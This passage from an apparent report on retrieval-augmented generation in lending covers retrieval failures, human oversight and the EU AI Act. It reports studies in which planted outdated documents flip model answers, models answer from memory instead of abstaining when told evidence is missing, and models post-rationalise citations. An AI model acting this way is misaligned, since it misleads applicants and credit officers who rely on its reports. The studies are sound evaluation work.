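*Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that if a lender changes a deadline from 30 to 60 days, a similarity search gives the old and new versions almost equal scores. The paper cites a test on versioned documents in which plain RAG answered 58% of questions correctly, compared with 90% for a system that tracks versions.

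The language model is unlikely to detect that the rule is outdated. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where an official source had reversed its earlier position. They took questions that a model answered correctly on its own and added one outdated document. With neutral wording, the document made 30% of a Llama model's answers and 37% of a Qwen model's wrong. When the prompt told the models to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. Even GPT-5.5, which answered nearly all the questions correctly on its own, no longer gave the correct answer to 74 of 83 medical questions after the document was added.

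A lender's prompt will usually contain an instruction of that kind, because the system's purpose is to apply the lender's policy. The model also cannot have learned an internal credit policy in training, so it has no correct answer of its own to compare with the old clause. In the same study, dates on the documents changed the answers only modestly, and large models reliably dropped the old rule only when the text stated when it had stopped applying.

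The resulting errors can look like ordinary answers. In *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* (2026), Wang, Jin and colleagues put 200 questions to Google's hosted retrieval service over about 73,000 Chinese administrative documents, many of them near-duplicates or old versions. Fifteen answers scored zero. Six were empty and two had no citation, which a reviewer would notice. The other seven were fluent but wrong, and cited 13 documents on average. One gave an allowance for new doctoral graduates as 80,000 yuan instead of 200,000. Wang and colleagues sell the rival system that scored better, and they did not trace how many of the seven errors came from old versions. Still, *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) describes the same pattern in legal research, where earlier tools invented citations and RAG tools tend to cite real documents that are out of date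 or incomplete.

Splitting documents into passages can also remove legally necessary context. *Chunking German Legal Code* (2026), a study of search in the German Civil Code, found that cutting at a fixed length routinely separates conditions from their consequences. Splitting along the code's own sections and subsections gave the best recall, which is the share of cases in which the search returns the needed passage. *LabourCrew* (2026), a paper on labour law, describes the same problem with provisos, where the search returns a passage that is on the right topic but legally incomplete.

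A bad split can also hide a passage from the search. In one of Leung and colleagues' examples, the passage explaining why typhoons hit the Philippines used only the words "the country", so the search gave it a low score. Such broken links accounted for 207 of their 239 splitting errors. Cross-references are harder still, and none of the methods in the German study followed them, so a clause that refers to "income as defined in section 12" may reach the model without section 12.

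### Queries, searches and rankings

When a question has several conditions, a search can return passages that meet only some of them. *Legal-DC* (2026), a benchmark for legal RAG, describes a failure in which the search found plenty of text about purchases but missed the provision that linked ownership to a duty to register. A query about a salaried employee on parental leave could similarly return many passages about salaried employees and miss the rules on parental leave.

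Wording also affects what the software retrieves. *CanLegalRAGBench* (Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues, 2026) tested 532 questions on Canadian case law, some in lay language and some in legal language. Basic search methods always did better with the legal wording. If a credit applicant writes that she is "at home with the baby", the search may miss a clause on parental leave unless the software translates her words into the policy's terms.

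Measured recall on legal text is often well below what a lender would want. The best of Zhao and colleagues' 46 configurations found about 46% of the listed judgments in its first ten results. That figure understates its usefulness, because a lawyer can often answer from any of several judgments. *Legal RAG Bench* (Butler and Butler, 2026) is closer to the credit case. It has 100 questions on an Australian criminal law manual, each written around one of 4,876 passages. The best embedding model retrieved the right passage 86% of the time, and two others did so 52% and 53% of the time.

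Butler and Butler's company makes the winning model. They deliberately worded the questions differently from the passages, so a lender might see better figures. The pipelines answered 73–95% of the questions correctly, more than retrieval alone would suggest, because other passages sometimes helped. An exception clause often appears in only one place, so other passages are less likely to help a credit pipeline that misses it.

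Retrieval can also fail within the right document. Kobeissi and Langlais (2026), in *Decomposing Retrieval Failures in RAG for Long-Document Financial Question Answering*, studied pipelines that find the right company filing but miss the page with the answer, after which the model extrapolates from what it has. A log entry showing that the search returned the current credit manual therefore doesn't establish that the model received the relevant passage, so somebody has to check which passage the search returned.

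The reranker cannot recover a passage that retrieval missed. *The Recall Ceiling of LLM Recommendation Reranking* (2026) proves that a reranker working from a fixed list cannot do better than the recall of that list. Its experiments concern recommendations rather than policy text, but the proof applies to any fixed list of candidates.

Rerankers also drop passages that the search found. *LexPath* (2026), a study of statute search, found that when the needed article was already in the top five, reranking pushed it out in 1.10–2.27% of queries. Those were the easy cases, since the article only had to stay in the top five, whereas a clause that the search ranked 30th has to move up 25 places to get there.

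Exception clauses seem particularly hard for rerankers to handle. *LimRank* (2025) reports that its language-model reranker fails more often when only one or two passages are relevant. *Inferential Question Answering* (2026) found that rerankers add little when the answer has to be inferred from a passage that doesn't state it. The parental leave clause has both features, because it has one current version and gives a method for calculating income, from which the model still has to work out whether the applicant can afford the loan.

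### Failures with the right passage in hand

When conflicting passages reach the model, it has to choose between them or combine them. *VersionRAG* (2025) gives an example from software documentation, where a search returned three versions that described the same function differently and the model gave the wrong answer. In *FinSAgent* (2026), failure to combine complementary or conflicting evidence accounted for 23–25% of basic RAG systems' errors on one set of financial questions.

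Models also misapply passages that are correct and complete. Zhao and colleagues gave three models the right judgments directly, and only 58–63% of the claims in the models' answers matched the experts' answers. With retrieved judgments, the figure fell to 42–49%. These were small or fairly fast models, and padding lowers the score as well as mistakes, so the gap between the two conditions is more informative than the percentages themselves. The unsupported claims included misapplied legal tests and confusion between "shall not" and "may not".

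Voboril (2026), in *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications*, built a prototype at Erste Bank in Austria that checks corporate loan applications against 36 policy rules, one at a time. The model is given each rule and does not have to search for it, so its misses mostly reflect errors in applying rules. The prototype found 11 of 13 known policy exceptions in 11 real applications. In one miss, the model recognised the exception but marked the rule as met because the application already mentioned the exception. In the other, the file listed conditions from an earlier loan, and the model could not tell which loan they belonged to.

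Thirteen exceptions are too few for a reliable error rate, and corporate files differ from consumer ones, but the design is still instructive. Of the prototype's 396 checks, 25 ended in "missing information", mainly because a rule referred to a document that the prototype could not open. These gaps are visible because every rule has its own line in the output, whereas a RAG recommendation has no line for a clause that the search failed to find.

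### The arithmetic for 1,000 applications

For the invented lender's 1,000 monthly applications that depend on an exception clause, suppose the three main steps perform as follows, with each rate applying only to the cases that survived the step before:

| Step | Assumed success rate | Cases still right | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval finds the clause | 95% | 950 | 50 |
| Reranking keeps it | 96% | 912 | 38 |
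| Generation applies it correctly | 97% | about 885 | about 27 |

The lender gets about 115 wrong recommendations a month, more than one in nine of these cases, although no step fails more than 5% of the time. Of these, 88 are omission errors, so a perfect language model would remove only the other 27. Raising retrieval's success rate from 95% to 99% would remove more, cutting the total to about 78.

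The assumed retrieval rate is optimistic compared with the legal benchmarks. At the 86% that Butler and Butler measured for their best embedding model, with the other two rates unchanged, about 199 recommendations would be wrong, 174 of them omissions. But the calculation counts every lost clause as a wrong recommendation. If the model abstains in some of those cases and refers them to an officer, the omission becomes visible and the total falls.

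### When failures are correlated

Each rate in the table applies only to the cases that passed the previous step, so the total stays at 115 even if the failures are correlated. Lenders rarely have rates like these. More often, somebody has tested each component separately with good input, and the lender multiplies the results.

Suppose such tests on the same 1,000 cases gave failure rates of 5%, 4% and 3%. If the same awkward clauses cause failures in every component, 50 cases fail in total, all of them omissions. If no case causes more than one component to fail, 120 cases fail, including 90 omissions. Multiplying the success rates gives an estimate of about 115 failures, which is valid only if the components fail independently.

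Separate tests can also be too optimistic, because a language model that does well on well-chosen passages may be less reliable when retrieval is poor. In Butler and Butler's experiment, GPT-5.2's answers stayed within the retrieved passages 97% of the time with the best embedding model, but only 87% and 82% of the time with the other two.

Applications that depend on the same clause tend to fail together, and this correlation matters more for oversight. If the 1,000 cases failed independently, the monthly total would usually stay within about 20 of 115, since the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.115 × 0.885), or about 10. But if forty applicants a month need the parental leave clause, splitting the clause badly or leaving an old version in place may spoil nearly all forty cases, so the total can jump after a routine policy update. Most people who take long parental leave are women, so the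 lender could also face a claim of indirect sex discrimination.

### How the applicant gets a fluent, cited and wrong decline

The invented lender's software splits its manuals into passages of fixed length. In the old manual, the whole parental leave clause fits into one passage. The current manual has a longer introduction to the chapter on income, so the clause is split across two passages. The first mentions parental leave but stops before the number of months. The second begins "In this case, the lender averages income over 24 months" and doesn't mention leave.

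The scoring system supplies a three-month income figure, so the template writes the query "parental leave, salaried employee, income over last three months". The old clause matches every part of the query and ranks first. The opening half of the current clause ranks lower. The half with the 24-month rule ranks 61st and is dropped, because the search keeps only 50 passages.

The reranker scores the old clause highest because that clause answers the query in full, and it drops the fragment of the current clause. The language model receives the old clause and four passages about instalment limits and proof of income. It counts only the last three months of income, finds the instalment above the limit and recommends declining the application, citing the old parental leave clause.

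An officer who checks this recommendation will find that the arithmetic is right, the payslips match the income figure, and the cited clause exists and specifies three months. The screen doesn't show the 24-month average, which would have put her within the limit. A stronger language model given the same five passages would probably still recommend declining, but explain it more clearly.

### Where an omission is easiest to find

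A person can find this error quickly by looking at the document collection. A search of the manuals for "parental leave" brings up two versions of the clause, and the index contains a passage that breaks off before the rule. The list of 50 candidates is less useful because it is missing half of the current clause. Reranking removes the other half, and the recommendation cites only the old version. Each step removes material that a person would need to recognise the omission, so the best place to look for omissions is early in the pipeline.

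Correcting an error early also affects more applicants. Repairing one passage and withdrawing one old document would fix all forty parental leave cases, whereas officers reviewing individual applications would have to catch the same error forty times. Leung and colleagues saw a similar effect when they changed how their pipeline split documents and passed more passages to the model. Total errors fell from 832 to 534, including a drop in splitting errors from 239 to 88 and in retrieval errors from 262 to 130.

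Generation errors rose from 272 to 288 after the changes in that experiment, probably because some questions that had failed at an earlier stage now reached the model and failed there. Improving the collection would not remove the invented lender's 27 generation errors either. A person needs to see the application, the governing clause and the recommendation side by side to find them.

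## Placing human checks on the documents, the retrieval and the reranking

An intervention point is a place in the pipeline where a named person can inspect, change, reject or stop what the system does. Most of the intervention points before generation are system-level checks, so the workload depends on how often the policy or the software changes, not on how many people apply for loans. The invented lender could divide the work like this:

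| Intervention point | Who acts | What they see | What they may change | What triggers the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document approval | Credit-policy owner | The new text beside the version it replaces | Admission to the collection, dates, products covered | A new or amended document |
| Withdrawal | Credit-policy owner | Every indexed passage from the old version | Removal from the live search | The date a replacement takes effect |
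| Passage splitting | Policy specialist | Each exception clause as it appears in the index | Where passages begin and end, headings | A new document or new splitting software |
| Passages kept and score cut-offs | Credit risk manager | Recall at several settings | The settings | A proposed change or a fall in recall |
| Reranker | Credit risk manager | Old and new models' results on the same test cases | Acceptance, rejection, return to the old model | Any change of model, including a vendor's update |
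| A live case | Credit officer | The application, the retrieved passages and the reason for the alert | The passages supplied, or the whole decision | An automatic alert |

Engineers propose most of the technical changes, but someone who knows credit policy should approve them. An engineer can see that a passage has dropped from third place to ninth, but may not know that it was the governing clause.

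### Approving and withdrawing documents

Before a document enters the collection, the credit-policy owner records its version number, the products it covers, the document it replaces, and the dates it takes effect and stops applying. The review dates and custodians' names that Quirini and colleagues attach to documents help an auditor, but the search cannot use them to determine whether a text is in force. For example, the lender may have replaced the three-month parental leave clause in June, after a custodian reviewed it in March.

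The owner also has to settle which rules apply to someone who applied before a policy change and is still waiting for a decision. If the lender uses the rules in force on the day of application, the old clause still applies to that person, and deleting it on the changeover date would create new errors. Instead, the search has to filter by application date.

When a new version takes effect, software lists every indexed passage that came from the old one. The owner confirms the list, an engineer removes the passages or enters their end date, and the owner searches for the clause to check that only the current text comes back. Marking a document as withdrawn has no effect if the search ignores the mark. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), a study of five systems that store records for AI agents, points out that a revoked policy passes every check on its origin, because it did come from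 the organisation. The software also has to check, when it reads a text, whether that text is still valid.

### Signing off the splitting, the search settings and the reranker

After each change to how the manual is split, a specialist can look up every exception clause in the index and check that the condition, the rule and any proviso are in the same passage, instead of rereading the whole manual. If the invented lender's policy has 60 exception clauses, this might take an afternoon.

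Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, split 131 Korean fire-safety laws and regulations by article and paragraph, and put the law's title in front of each of the 4,467 resulting units. A similar heading, such as "Income: parental leave", would have helped the search find the separated half of the invented lender's clause, which never mentions leave. About 2% of the Korean provisions contained tables or formulas that existed only as images, which a language model transcribed and the researchers corrected by hand. Credit manuals often put limits in tables, so the specialist should check those too.

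Keeping more passages makes it more likely that the governing clause is among them. With the better of Chae and colleagues' two embedding models, recall was 54% in the first 10 results, 62% in the first 20 and 73% in the first 50. But a longer list takes longer to rerank. *Beyond Recall Saturation* (2026), a paper on legal search, cut its usual 300 candidates to 100 and passed 5 of them on in a test meant to resemble live use. The credit risk manager should see which clauses such a cut would lose. In the parental leave case, the 24-month rule ranked 61st, so it would have reached the reranker with a limit of 100, though the reranker might still have dropped it.

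A score cut-off sets the lowest similarity at which the system treats a passage as usable. The tax RAG system in *Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence* (2026) returns no answer when its best passage falls below the cut-off. No single value is right for every system, because each embedding model spreads its scores differently. Someone has to set the cut-off again, using test cases, whenever the embedding model changes.

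A new reranker needs the same treatment, however well it does on public benchmarks. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) tested six open-source rerankers on public defenders' searches, and five did worse than a rule that accepts every search result. Training the best one on the defenders' own data improved it considerably. When comparing the old and new models, the credit risk manager should read the clauses that only the old one kept, since an improved average can hide the loss of a rare exception. Vendor contracts should require notice of updates and allow a return to the previous model.

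### Testing retrieval by hand

These sign-offs depend on a set of test cases with known answers. Credit-policy staff write realistic applications and mark the governing clause for each before they see any search results. A second person should mark a share of them independently, because disagreement may mean the policy itself is unclear. The cases then go through the live query template, since staff typing their own queries would probably mention the unusual circumstance that the template leaves out.

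For each case, a person records whether the current clause is among the 50 candidates and whether it is among the five passages left after reranking. A clause split across two passages counts as found only if both are present. Apparent misses are worth rechecking, because a manual may state the same rule in more than one place. For *CanLegalRAGBench*, experts read the documents retrieved for 30 queries, chosen to cover different provinces and legal issues, and any relevant documents were added to the answer key.

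Suppose the search misses the clause in 15 of 300 cases. Recall is 285/300, or 95%, but another 300 cases would give a slightly different figure. A standard way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured recall (0.95), n is the number of cases (300) and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from about 92% to 97%, so the search could be missing the clause in about 30 to 80 of every 1,000 similar applications.

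Suppose reranking then keeps the clause in 274 of the 285 remaining cases. Recall after reranking is 274/300, or 91%, with an interval of about 88% to 94%. The 15 cases where retrieval missed the clause need work on the documents, the query or the search, and the 11 where reranking dropped it need work on the reranker.

This calculation assumes that the 300 cases resemble the applications the lender applies the result to. A random sample of 300 from the lender's 10,000 monthly applications would include only about 30 that depend on an exception clause. If all 15 misses fell among those 30, recall on exceptions would be 50% while overall recall stayed at 95%. Only 40 applicants a month need the parental leave clause, so a random sample of 300 has a 30% chance of including none of them.

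Exception clauses therefore need their own sample, for instance five cases for each of the 60 clauses. Five successes out of five are still compatible with a true miss rate of up to 45% for that clause. In practice they are more reassuring, because a badly split or outdated clause tends to fail every time. Fifteen misses in this sample might come from only three clauses, which the policy owner could repair in a morning.

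The same clustering makes the overall interval too narrow. With m cases per clause and a correlation of ρ between them, n cases give about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, the 300 cases are equivalent to about 100 independent ones, and the interval around 95% widens to about 89% to 98%. To estimate monthly errors, the lender also has to weight each clause by the number of applicants who need it.

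### Alerts that call a person during a case

However good the tests, some applications will still lack the right material. Four automatic alerts can stop such a case before the language model writes anything:

- **No passage above the cut-off.** The officer searches the manual by hand and either supplies the right passage or decides without the system.
- **Conflicting versions.** The officer confirms which version applies and reports the other to the policy owner.
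- **A mandatory clause missing.** A table links facts in the application to clause numbers, and software checks that each required clause is present.
- **Too little material to answer.** A separate model judges whether the passages are enough, and the officer finds what is missing.

Alerts based on search scores need little computation but miss many questions that the indexed documents can't answer. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, removed the answers to two sets of questions from an index of Wikipedia passages and tested several detectors. One that used only the search scores caught 16% of the unanswerable questions in one set and 37% in the other, at a setting meant to limit false alarms to 5% of answerable questions. A reranking model caught 26% and 39% at the same limit, and 46% and 61% when the limit rose to 10%. A language model used as a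 strict judge caught 61% and 71%, but it also rejected 28% and 36% of the answerable questions.

If the reranking model's rates at the 5% limit carried over to the invented lender, each month it would catch 23 to 34 of the 88 omission errors and send officers about 500 cases where nothing was missing. Officers who find a real problem in only about one alert in twenty may soon stop looking carefully.

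The lender can't rely on the language model to act on an alert either. Chandradevan and colleagues also had the search tool report a failure whenever the answer was missing. Three of the models then mostly declined to answer, and their average abstention rate rose from 24% to 84%. But the rate for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 rose only from 1.4% to 3.2%, because they answered from memory instead. They were right 39% of the time, and they are unlikely to do as well on a lender's internal policy. The pipeline itself should therefore stop the case after an alert and send it to an officer.

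Asking the model to decide for itself whether it has enough material is also unreliable:

- Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, tested more than 30 models. The best refused correctly in 73% of flawed cases with one document and 47% with several. A refusal counted only if the model also gave the right reason, so a plain alert would do somewhat better.
- In Miao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseRAG*, which used business queries that included legal and financial ones, the best of 13 models refused in 43% of the cases where material was missing.
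- Chae and colleagues withheld a provision to which another provision referred, and offered "cannot be determined" as an answer. Five models chose it in 43–72% of cases.

Most of these models are a year or more old, but newer models are not reliably better. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) tested 27 models on questions about features added to the game Minecraft after the models' documents ended. They found no significant link between a model's release date or size and how often it admitted that it lacked the answer. Simple retrieval raised the average rate of such admissions from 17% to 56%. Keeping ten passages instead of five lowered the rate. Adding query rewriting and reranking together also lowered it, in all 12 models tested this way. An upgrade meant to find more clauses can therefore make a model less likely to admit that it lacks the answer, so a lender should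 test both retrieval and abstention after each change.

Tuning the language model may have a similar effect. Quirini and colleagues periodically tune theirs on past credit decisions to match the bank's tone and format. When Chae and colleagues trained two models further on legal text, the models answered more questions correctly but abstained less often when a provision was missing.

A separate check before generation looks more promising. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, told 12 open models to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer, and the models still answered 40–99% of those questions. Chen and colleagues then built a small checker that reads only the question and the passages. It scored the sufficient version of an example above the insufficient version 84% of the time, compared with 78% for a leading commercial model and 50% for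 guessing. It takes under 40 milliseconds, so a lender could run it on every application. But it still gets about one pair in six wrong, and the lender has to choose the score that triggers an alert.

Checking that there is enough material to answer a question will not reliably catch a superseded clause, because that clause does answer the question. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, told three small models to abstain when the context was insufficient. They almost never answered when the evidence was missing, but when one fluent passage supported a wrong answer, they answered 42% of the questions, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error. Setiawan's models did much better on missing evidence than Chen and colleagues' models, perhaps because they had to fill in a field marked "answer" or "abstain" each time, a format that a lender can copy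 at no cost.

Results on conflicting passages vary widely. Claude Sonnet 4 caught every contradiction in *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), but only 26% of those in Miao and colleagues' test, where the best model reached 44%. Explicit instructions about conflicts were associated with better results for all 13 models they tested, but only two of those models refused significantly more often when given instructions about missing material.

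If every passage carries a clause number and a version, ordinary software can detect conflicting versions by comparing these labels, without a language model's judgement. It should do so before reranking. In the parental leave case, the 50 candidates included the old clause and half of the current one, so a comparison at that stage would have raised an alert, but only the old clause was left after reranking. The software can also look up each passage in the register of approved documents, which would identify an old clause even if the search returned nothing from its replacement.

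The missing-clause alert should compare clause numbers too. *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD* (2026) tested software that looks for particular types of clause in contracts. For 45% of the questions where the contract had no such clause, the software still returned at least one candidate passage. A similar tool in the credit pipeline could return a related passage in place of the missing clause and prevent the alert from going off.

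### Supplying mandatory clauses by rule

If the software can identify which clause an application requires, it can fetch that clause instead of alerting an officer. For example, when an application records parental leave, the software could add the current parental leave clause to the model's input, whatever the search returns. This would fix the omission for all forty applicants a month. The Erste Bank prototype goes further and supplies every rule without a search.

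The closest experiment is in *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (Bacellar, 2026), which studies documents that cancel earlier ones. A notice that a software flaw has been fixed may share few words with the original warning. In one example, the notice ranked 420th out of 2,300 documents for a question about whether the flaw was still open. Bacellar added a second lookup that collects other documents on the same subject and checks which is in force. A search counted as successful only if it returned the controlling document. The second lookup raised the success rate from 27% to 98% for security advisories, from 17% to 93% for overruled US Supreme Court decisions, and from 6% to 77% for drug records.

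The main weakness of such rules is that the software cannot always tell from the query which records belong together, as happened with the drug records. A lender's rule would not be triggered if the application form had no field for parental leave and the applicant mentioned it only in a letter. Nor would a missing-clause alert based on the same field. The lender could instead give the model all 60 exception clauses every time. At 200 words each, they total about 12,000 words, which current models can read. But the model would then have to choose the right clause, so some omission errors might become generation errors.

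Fixed rules are still the better choice when the deciding fact is in a structured field. They cost less than alerts and do not depend on an officer's attention. The human work moves to the credit-policy owner, who must approve the table of facts and clauses and update it with every policy change. Alerts are then needed only for cases the table does not cover, so there should be fewer of them, and officers can take each one more seriously.

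### Real-time, systemic and compliance oversight

These checks involve people in different departments, working on different timescales. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, offer a way to organise them. Their framework, which grew out of an expert seminar in 2025, defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce its risks. It has at least three layers, which fit the credit pipeline as follows:

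| Layer | Purpose | In the credit pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Stop or correct single outputs before they cause harm | A credit officer handles alerts and supplies missing clauses |
| Systemic | Find patterns across cases and change the system or the way people use it | The credit-policy owner and credit risk manager test retrieval, withdraw documents and approve changes |
| Compliance | Enforce legal and contractual duties | A compliance officer checks that withdrawals and tests happened on time, and can demand changes |

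Gaube and colleagues also say that overseers at each layer must have the right information, notice it, interpret it correctly, and have the authority and a practical way to act. In the parental leave case, the credit officer lacks the information because the current clause is not on the screen. Training the officer to be more sceptical would not supply it. The policy owner can see both versions of the clause but not the application. The officer therefore needs a quick way to report a suspicious case, and the owner needs the power to remove a passage the same day.

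One person can work in more than one layer, but each task should have a single owner. When Gaube and colleagues applied their template to a hiring system, they found that two official overseers might each leave the work to the other. The same could easily happen if a policy owner assumes that engineers remove old passages while the engineers wait for instructions. Gaube and colleagues tried the template in four fields to see whether it was practical, but did not measure whether it led people to catch more errors.

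### Are these checks human oversight under Article 14?

A sceptical supervisor could argue that approving documents and testing a search engine are ordinary quality control, which belongs under the Act's requirements for data governance and accuracy, while Article 14 focuses on the risks that remain. If document approval counted as oversight, a lender could relabel its existing document management and give its credit officers nothing new. The policy owner also never sees individual applications, so she cannot disregard or reverse the output in a particular case, which Article 14(4)(d) requires overseers to be able to do.

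Article 14(3) expressly includes measures that the provider builds into the system. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), who worked with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, treat Article 14 as one of the requirements that providers must meet from the design stage in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. Retrieval tests also help people detect anomalies, as Article 14(4)(a) requires.

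Only some of these checks count as human oversight, because a measure built in by the provider must also help a person oversee the system in use. An alert that stops a case and shows an officer the conflicting clauses does that. So does a monthly retrieval test, if the person who reads the results can withdraw a document or pause the pipeline. A rule that silently adds the parental leave clause improves accuracy but involves no one overseeing the system, and approving the first set of documents before launch is closer to data governance.

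The lender needs all of these measures whatever their legal label, but it should not describe them all as human oversight in its Article 14 documentation. Punzi and colleagues call meeting the technical requirements only a first level of compliance, and say that full compliance also depends on how the organisation works. If the invented lender had only the upstream checks, and they missed the old clause, nobody could reverse the applicant's decline.

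## What a reviewer can verify in a generated recommendation

The credit officer who opens the parental leave case sees a short text that might read: "The applicant is a salaried employee on parental leave with an income of €1,500 a month. For such applicants, the credit policy counts average income over the last three months. The instalment of €600 is 40% of this income and exceeds the 35% limit. The credit score indicates a moderate risk of default. Decline, because the loan is not affordable." The text cites the parental leave clause and the clause that sets the 35% limit.

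### The decline, claim by claim

This text makes or implies at least eight claims, and they take very different kinds of checking:

| Claim | What checking it takes | What the officer would find |
|---|---|---|
| Her income is €1,500 a month | Her bank statements | True for the last four months, but €3,000 for the twenty before |
| The clause counts the last three months | The cited passage | The passage says so |
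| The clause is in force (implied) | Its version date and the register of approved documents | The lender has replaced it |
| €600 is 40% of €1,500 and above the limit | A calculator and the limit clause | Correct |
| The clause covers her situation (implied) | Knowledge of credit policy | A judgement, not a lookup |
| No other clause changes the result (implied) | A search of the whole manual | The text cannot settle it |
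| The score reflects her risk | Repayment records of many borrowers | The text cannot settle it |
| The instalment is why the system recommends a decline | Running the system again with altered input | The text cannot settle it |

A careful officer can check income, quotations, version dates and arithmetic against their sources without special training. In this case, the officer could find the error by checking the version date, but the recommendation does not mention that date.

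Deciding whether a clause applies is harder. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, a 2026 position paper on legal research, argues that a real source may not justify the claim attached to it. Whether it does depends on factors including the jurisdiction, the date and the status of the source. A credit officer similarly has to decide whether the clause covers the loan product, and whether it covers someone who has returned to work two days a week or only people on full leave. Two experienced officers may disagree, and then the policy owner has to decide.

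Rereading will not reveal a clause that the model never received. An officer who happens to remember the 24-month rule would catch the error, but only by using prior knowledge.

An officer cannot confirm or refute a credit score from one file. If the score puts an applicant's risk of default at 8%, that estimate could be sound whether she repays or defaults. The officer can check whether the score used the right income, which in this case it did not, but judging whether 8% is a sound estimate for people like her requires results from many loans.

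### Correct citations and faithful ones

The last row of the table concerns faithfulness, which means whether a text or citation reflects what the model relied on. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this from correctness. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement. A correct citation is also faithful if the model received the document and the document had a causal effect on the statement. A model can instead produce an answer it learned in training and then attach a passage that seems to fit, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. The resulting citation may be correct, and a reader cannot distinguish it from a faithful one.

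One experiment tested whether Command R+, a model its developer had trained to cite sources, cites passages for their meaning. The model first answered questions from five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then took a short phrase that the model had supported with a citation, typically two to four word fragments long, added it to the end of a different passage, and asked the same question again. A model that cites by meaning has little reason to cite the altered passage. Among the answers that repeated the phrase, Command R+ cited the altered passage for it in 12% of cases when the passage was a random one, 57% when the passage was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited the passage for something else.

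The widely quoted 57% figure is probably too high as a general rate. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control run without the planted words. They also scored every answer, including those that did not repeat the planted words. With relevant but uncited passages, the model followed the planted words in 14%, 9% and 15% of cases on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and in 3% on a set based on web pages. The control run also showed that when an answer already cites the passage elsewhere, the model tends to keep citing it regardless of what the researchers plant, so a count that includes these cases makes the problem look much larger than it is.

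Khan and Bhuyan compared the base model with three search agents that other groups had trained from it by rewarding correct answers. The agents gave better answers, but the study found no improvement in how faithfully they cited, though it could only detect shifts of about seven percentage points or more. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) examined the internals of another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and found that its decisions to cite depend heavily on shallow cues, such as the same name appearing in the question and the passage. Larger models may work differently. The planting test also has a weakness, because the altered passage contains the words of the answer, so citing it is a less serious error than citing an unrelated passage.

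A language model cannot have memorised a lender's internal policy, so the greater concern in credit is that the proposed outcome will influence the model's reasons. The model receives the scoring system's proposal before it writes those reasons, so it could start from a proposed decline and select a policy clause to justify it.

According to Wallat and colleagues, if someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, a faithful system should change its statement or draw on other evidence. A lender can test this. An engineer edits a copy of the parental leave clause to say 24 months, which puts the loan within the limit, and runs the case again. The recommendation should change from decline to approve. If the system still recommends a decline and gives another reason, the recommendation did not depend on the clause. A few dozen such tests after each model change would be enough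 to reveal a serious problem, but an officer reviewing a single file cannot run them.

A recommendation can be wrong even when its citation is faithful. In the parental leave case, the model very likely relied on the clause it cited, and the clause supports the sentence, but the decline is still wrong. Faithfulness matters more for the explanation that the GDPR entitles the applicant to, which has to describe what the system actually did.

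### How often the tools are wrong

The best public measurements of RAG tools in professional use come from law. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024) reports the first preregistered test of commercial legal research tools, some of which vendors had advertised as free of hallucinations. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, though these figures are now dated.

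A newer Stanford study gives little comfort. Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, put 1,647 yes-or-no questions about US state unemployment insurance to the survey tools of the same two vendors. Westlaw AI answered 58% correctly and Lexis+ AI 64%, where answering "yes" every time would have scored 50%. They failed in opposite directions:

| Tool | Share of existing provisions found | Share of "yes" answers that were right |
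|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 91% | 50% |
| Lexis+ AI | 29% | 69% |

A reviewer who checks every "yes" from Westlaw AI will find the errors, but this takes a lot of work. The same check on Lexis+ AI will show that most answers are correct, but it won't reveal the seven in ten provisions that the tool left out. Such omissions are the greater danger in credit decisions. Afane and colleagues also found that the systems misread statutory exceptions, and the parental leave case depends on that kind of clause.

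The percentages need some care, partly because Westlaw's tool accepts only 300 characters per query, so the researchers had to cut the context they gave it. Members of the team had also built a competing tool, STARA, which scored 83%. They checked its apparent errors and found that many were provisions government lawyers had missed in the reference list. Correcting for these raised STARA's score to 92%. They did not make the same correction for the commercial tools, so the true accuracy of those tools may be somewhat different.

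Those missed provisions matter for oversight in general because the government lawyers had worked on their list for over six months. In Vals AI's *VLAIR* study of 200 US legal research questions, which used answers from July 2025, lawyers without AI scored 69% on a weighted measure of accuracy, sources and presentation, while four AI products scored 74–78%. Vendors could withdraw before publication, so the published AI scores are probably too favorable. Even so, an officer who disagrees with the system may be wrong, and a lender should record why officers depart from a recommendation as carefully as it records the recommendation.

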